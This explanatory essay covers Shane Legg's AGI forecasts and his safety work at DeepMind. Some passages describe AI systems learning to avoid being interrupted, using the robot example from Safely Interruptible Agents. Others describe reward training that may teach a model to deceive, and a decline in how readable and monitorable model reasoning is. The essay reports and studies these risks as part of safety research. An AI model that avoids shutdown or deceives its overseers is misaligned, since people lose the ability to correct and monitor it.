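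The sceptical website Boys Who Cried AI, in its entry *Shane Legg*, lists his 2011 forecast among failed predictions because 2018 passed without human-level AI. But Legg had given human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, so he expected that year to pass without it. The entry also attributes a quotation to him that isn't in the interview it cites, where he answered the question about dates with only the years 2018, 2028 and 2050. It would be fairer to criticise the forecast because 2025, his most likely year, has also passed, though this is weak evidence against it because the 2011 curve gave that year a chance of only about 8%.

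Patel, by contrast, treated the forecast as an example of foresight, and asked Legg how he had made such an accurate estimate before the trends behind it took hold. The forecast could not yet be called accurate, because 2028 was still five years away. Legg corrected part of the premise, pointing out that deep learning was getting started around 2008.

A better reason to take Legg's record seriously is that he kept to his date, so events can count against his forecast. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions looked no different from past ones that had failed. At the end of 2009, the year Legg thought most likely was about 15 years away, within that range. Someone who always says 15 years would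 have said 2038 by 2023, but Legg still said 2028.

None of this shows that the forecast changed anyone else's estimate. Under the original post, a reader, Tim Tyler, said his own 2008 estimate matched Legg's to the year, and Shulman was not persuaded. Patel asked about the forecast because it already seemed plausible to him. News reports in 2025 and 2026 treated it as the opinion of a senior figure at Google DeepMind. Legg's position is reason enough to report the forecast, but the coverage doesn't show whether readers found it convincing.

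### Other forecasts in 2026

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, sooner than he had previously thought, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). His date is close to Legg's, though he has a more demanding kind of machine in mind. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes his "Einstein Test", in which a system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to work out general relativity. That is closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg did not expect until the early 2030s when he last gave a date for it, so Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two. Legg's forecast is unlikely to have changed Hassabis's mind, because it had been 50% by 2028 for three years when Hassabis moved his own date.

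A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. It was asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that it happens this century. A machine could qualify as minimal AGI and still fall far short of this milestone, since most people couldn't do the work of a top radiologist or a leading tax lawyer.

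Different definitions probably explain a good part of the twenty-year gap, but it is hard to say how much. Legg's forecast is also hard to compare with those on the forecasting site Metaculus, because one of the site's long-running AGI questions includes assembling a model car among its requirements, and Legg's definition includes no physical tasks. The panel may also have been too cautious. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than the experts did, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Legg belongs to that last group, but Todd's scores cover only 18 months, and a good record of predicting next year's systems is weak evidence that someone can predict when AGI will arrive.

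## What did Legg do to make AGI and its risks a concern at DeepMind?

Legg was worried about AGI before DeepMind existed. His clearest contribution there was recruiting people for technical safety research and leading that work. Demis Hassabis announced AGI as the company's aim and raised the money for it, while Mustafa Suleyman pushed hardest for outside oversight, though his efforts largely failed. DeepMind's success helped start the sort of race Legg had warned about.

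### What he believed at the start

On 31 October 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, Legg spoke about machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, describes Legg's last slide, the "Halloween Scenario". Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would manage 10^15 calculations per second. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. Wood spelled out the danger that an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent on such a machine. Legg expected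 that by then there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

Supercomputers of that speed arrived in 2022, and nobody has a theory that guarantees safety. But today's leading systems took a different route, and owe much more to training on huge amounts of text than to neuroscience.

Legg wanted to fund AGI research rather than delay it. In a blog post from August 2009, which the LessWrong page *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes, he criticised the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that had given him a prize. In his view, the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could be safe. Legg thought that relying on a single, highly constrained project meant "almost certain failure". He proposed a kind of venture capital firm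 that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. The firm would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team began to make serious progress, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

In a 2011 interview, Legg called making a human-level machine safe a "chicken and egg issue". Researchers could not agree on what intelligence was or how such a machine would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky. One reader objected that researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that they were safe and only then build within that range. Legg's plan also depends on someone noticing serious progress in time, and on the team being willing to change course once it is ahead.

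Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of it happening within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. These figures assume that the AI is badly done, so they are not his overall estimate of the chance of extinction. He thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

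Legg said that reducing the risk would take much more money, but that the biggest obstacle was cultural. He expected serious study of the risk to stay on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. But he feared that once the mainstream started to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and begin an arms race.

### Building a safety team

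Hassabis, rather than Legg, announced the aim. At a conference by San Francisco Bay in August 2010, he told the audience he would talk about approaches to building AGI, and JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes him stalling before he said the word. Hassabis also won the company's first funding, according to remarks Sebastian Mallaby made at CFR, the American foreign policy think tank. He met the investor Peter Thiel at a conference of AI enthusiasts, got his attention by talking about chess, and raised about $2 million for half the company. The Singularity Institute ran that conference, so Legg's connections may have helped, but Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind centred on Hassabis, credits Hassabis's pitch. Google DeepMind still says AI will ultimately lead to AGI.

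Safety work took longer to start. Legg told Patel in 2023 that DeepMind had "always had an AGI safety group", but in the same answer he dated the first hire to about 2013, three years after the founding. That person had already published on AGI safety but would only work on it part-time, because he feared that giving up other research would hurt his career. This is the cultural obstacle Legg had described in 2011. For the first few years, the "group" can hardly have been more than Legg and whoever shared his interest.

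By January 2017 DeepMind had about 400 employees. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a reprint of a *Business Insider* profile, says that Legg led the company's work on AI safety and spent much of his time hiring and deciding where to direct its research. He spoke in public much less than Hassabis and Suleyman, which makes his influence harder to trace.

The profile's example of the safety work is a "big red button" for stopping a machine that misbehaves. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford did that research, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), so Legg's part was to lead the programme it belonged to. A machine that learns from reward may also learn from being stopped. In their example, a robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but whenever it rains someone has to switch it off and carry it in. The robot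 loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong worked out when a learning program will end up behaving as if nobody had ever interrupted it, and found that some standard methods, including Q-learning, already meet those conditions.

Legg and five other researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI wrote the most influential safety paper from those years, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Some goals, such as a good backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the first. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

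In May 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, so by then the concern was no longer unusual among leaders of AI companies.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind described an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, that analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The same month, the company published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with Rohin Shah as first author and Legg among the 30 authors. The paper concentrates on people deliberately using AI to do harm and AI systems knowingly acting against their developers' intentions. It uses the scale that Legg and his colleagues had proposed in 2023 to define its scope, which is systems at the 99th-percentile level.

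### The ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for one, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, so the deal's best-known safeguard owed more to him than to Legg. Hassabis chose Google over other bidders mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

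The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The guests included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who both later backed OpenAI. In a passage the review quotes, Mallaby writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. The board never became an effective independent check. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

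In 2017 DeepMind also opened an "ethics and society" unit to study the wider effects of AI. According to Dawn, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick wrote the announcement, which started from the premise that AI should remain under meaningful human control. Legg's name isn't on it. His work was technical, and DeepMind could do it without Google giving up any control.

### How Legg would make AGI safe

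In 2023 Legg told Patel that trying to contain a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy". He thought developers should instead build one that reasons about ethics before it acts. For a hard decision, the system would list its options, predict what would follow from each, judge the results by ethical principles and then choose. Legg wanted it to understand ethics at least as well as a very good ethicist. He thought society should decide which principles it followed. He said this was his own view and that others at Google DeepMind had different ones.

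He was also criticizing the kind of training he had helped develop. He said a language model that answers at once is blurting out the first thing that comes to mind. Adjusting those first reactions with feedback helps, but it is like "trying to train yourself out of a bad habit", and he doubted the result would be robust.

Patel pointed out that a system can understand an ethical code without following it. A model that has read Mao, for example, also understands Maoist ethics. He also asked whether rewarding a system for seeming to behave well might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that such training had "some dangerous aspects", and said it was more robust to question the system at length about its understanding and have people check its reasoning, both before release and in use. This approach works only if people can read the reasoning and if the reasoning they read actually determines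 what the system does.

Three years later, researchers at his company warned that the first of these conditions was in danger. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote *The case for reasoning transparency* for the launch of the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. Phoenix reports that they saw a "worrying" decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix such problems. Сизов (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* that one of their proposals is to limit how much step-by-step computation a model can do without leaving a readable record. Another is to make developers show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor.

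### The DeepMind Institute

Legg is one of the institute's three directors and its managing editor, which gives him a public role that he mostly avoided in DeepMind's early years. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the directors' launch essay names cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with the possible loss of control over future systems that improve themselves. The directors also expect the remaining gaps between AI and human abilities to close soon. The worry from the Halloween talk now appears in an essay signed by Google DeepMind's chair and a senior Google executive.

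Besides Shah and Dragan's essay, the DeepMind Institute opened with three others:

- Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption.
- Stephen Cave argues for a cautious utopianism that learns from the failures of the twentieth century.
- Hassabis proposes a US-led body to test the most advanced models. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of release. Сизов adds that Hassabis would allow stronger measures if the situation became serious enough, possibly including a coordinated slowdown.

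The institute says in its disclaimer that the essays are conversation starters and "should not be read as Google's official view". At least some of them disagree with Legg's thinking. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), published within about a week of the launch, suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of many agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model, whereas Legg's minimal AGI is a single agent. The disclaimer also means that Google has promised nothing. Shah and Dragan criticised a competitor's model, and an equally critical essay about one of Google's would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

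Legg was careful when he commented on policy himself. Days before the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow the release of their most advanced models without pausing development. Legg told the *Financial Times* that AI was advancing "very, very fast" and that its capabilities must not get ahead of safety. He called Amodei's proposal "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but said the details needed discussion. His comments fell well short of a commitment to slow down, but they fit his 2009 plan, in which safety becomes the main concern once a team is making serious progress.

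### Did DeepMind make AGI more dangerous?

DeepMind may have done more to speed up AI than to make it safe. When Patel suggested this, Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", but added that it was hard to judge what would have happened otherwise. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had changed some people's minds, and DeepMind could take on bigger projects than most academic groups. But ImageNet, the set of labelled images behind the 2012 breakthrough, came from elsewhere and attracted a lot of investment. Researchers often find that someone else is about to publish the same idea, so Legg thought much of DeepMind's work would have happened "before too long anyway".

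Legg said that DeepMind had for years talked openly about AGI safety, hired people to work on it and published papers. He thought this had given the field some credibility when AGI was still a fringe term. That is plausible, and his difficulty hiring supports it, since an employer matters more to a field when researchers fear that joining it will hurt their careers.

His argument that the ideas were in the air is weaker as a defence, because DeepMind also affected how much money and publicity AI received. Mallaby said at CFR that the company staged the AlphaGo match with a $1 million prize and all the media it could find, and that this took AI out of "total nerd obscurity". Google was soon spending nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research. Other researchers might have had the same ideas a year or two later without causing the same rush.

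The clearest effect on another company is the founding of OpenAI. In Mallaby's account, Musk became interested in AI after Hassabis told him that an AI could follow people to Mars. He tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and then set up OpenAI with Sam Altman in 2015 as DeepMind's first rival. They presented it as a more virtuous alternative to Google. The competition was close to the arms race Legg had feared in 2011, although it was open and his own company's success started it. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best researchers together in one team, something like the Manhattan Project. The reviewer of Mallaby's book says Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but the reviewer isn't convinced.

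Legg's own influence on OpenAI is easiest to document through the 2017 paper on human preferences. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions. The method made the model safer and also much more useful, and Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Safety research that Legg co-wrote therefore helped produce the product that intensified the race. He could hardly have foreseen this in 2017, but it shows why it is difficult to assess contributions to safety and capabilities separately.

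There is less evidence that Legg influenced Anthropic. Legg says he has known Amodei since about 2005 and has talked with him on and off about AGI safety, and Amodei was another author of the 2017 paper. It would be conjecture to say that Legg shaped Amodei's views or Anthropic's founding. Anthropic published a policy tying safety measures to its models' capabilities in September 2023, before DeepMind did. Legg told Patel soon afterwards that DeepMind had been thinking about something similar but that it was hard to put down anything concrete. Google DeepMind published its own version in May 2024.

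AI companies also didn't need Legg's influence to say they were worried. Mallaby said that every early lab began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity". Legg had said it earlier than most, but Mallaby's remark suggests that such statements do little to restrain a company once it has competitors.

### Should a laboratory aim for AGI at all?

Some researchers object to AGI as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement about what researchers are trying to build, and makes choices about values look purely technical. They also think that the promise of a general system lets developers put off deciding what it is for, and that people outside the field get too little say. They want researchers to set more specific and more varied goals.

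The disagreements over whether AGI had arrived in September 2026 support the first of these points. DeepMind's own record partly supports the call for specific goals. AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, led to a Nobel Prize, but Legg told Patel that it was probably not on the path to AGI. He also mentioned projects on fusion, weather forecasting and deforestation, and said that DeepMind did not "only do AGI type work". A laboratory that aims for AGI can therefore also pursue narrower goals, although some of its most useful results then owe little to that aim.

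The best argument for naming AGI as DeepMind's goal is that it gave Legg a reason to hire safety researchers years before any system was dangerous enough to need them. A company that planned only to predict protein structures or play Go would have had little use for researchers who studied how to keep control of a machine more intelligent than its makers. But this justifies the goal only for a company that would have built such machines anyway, because if the company could have chosen not to, the goal itself helps create the danger that the safety team was hired to address.
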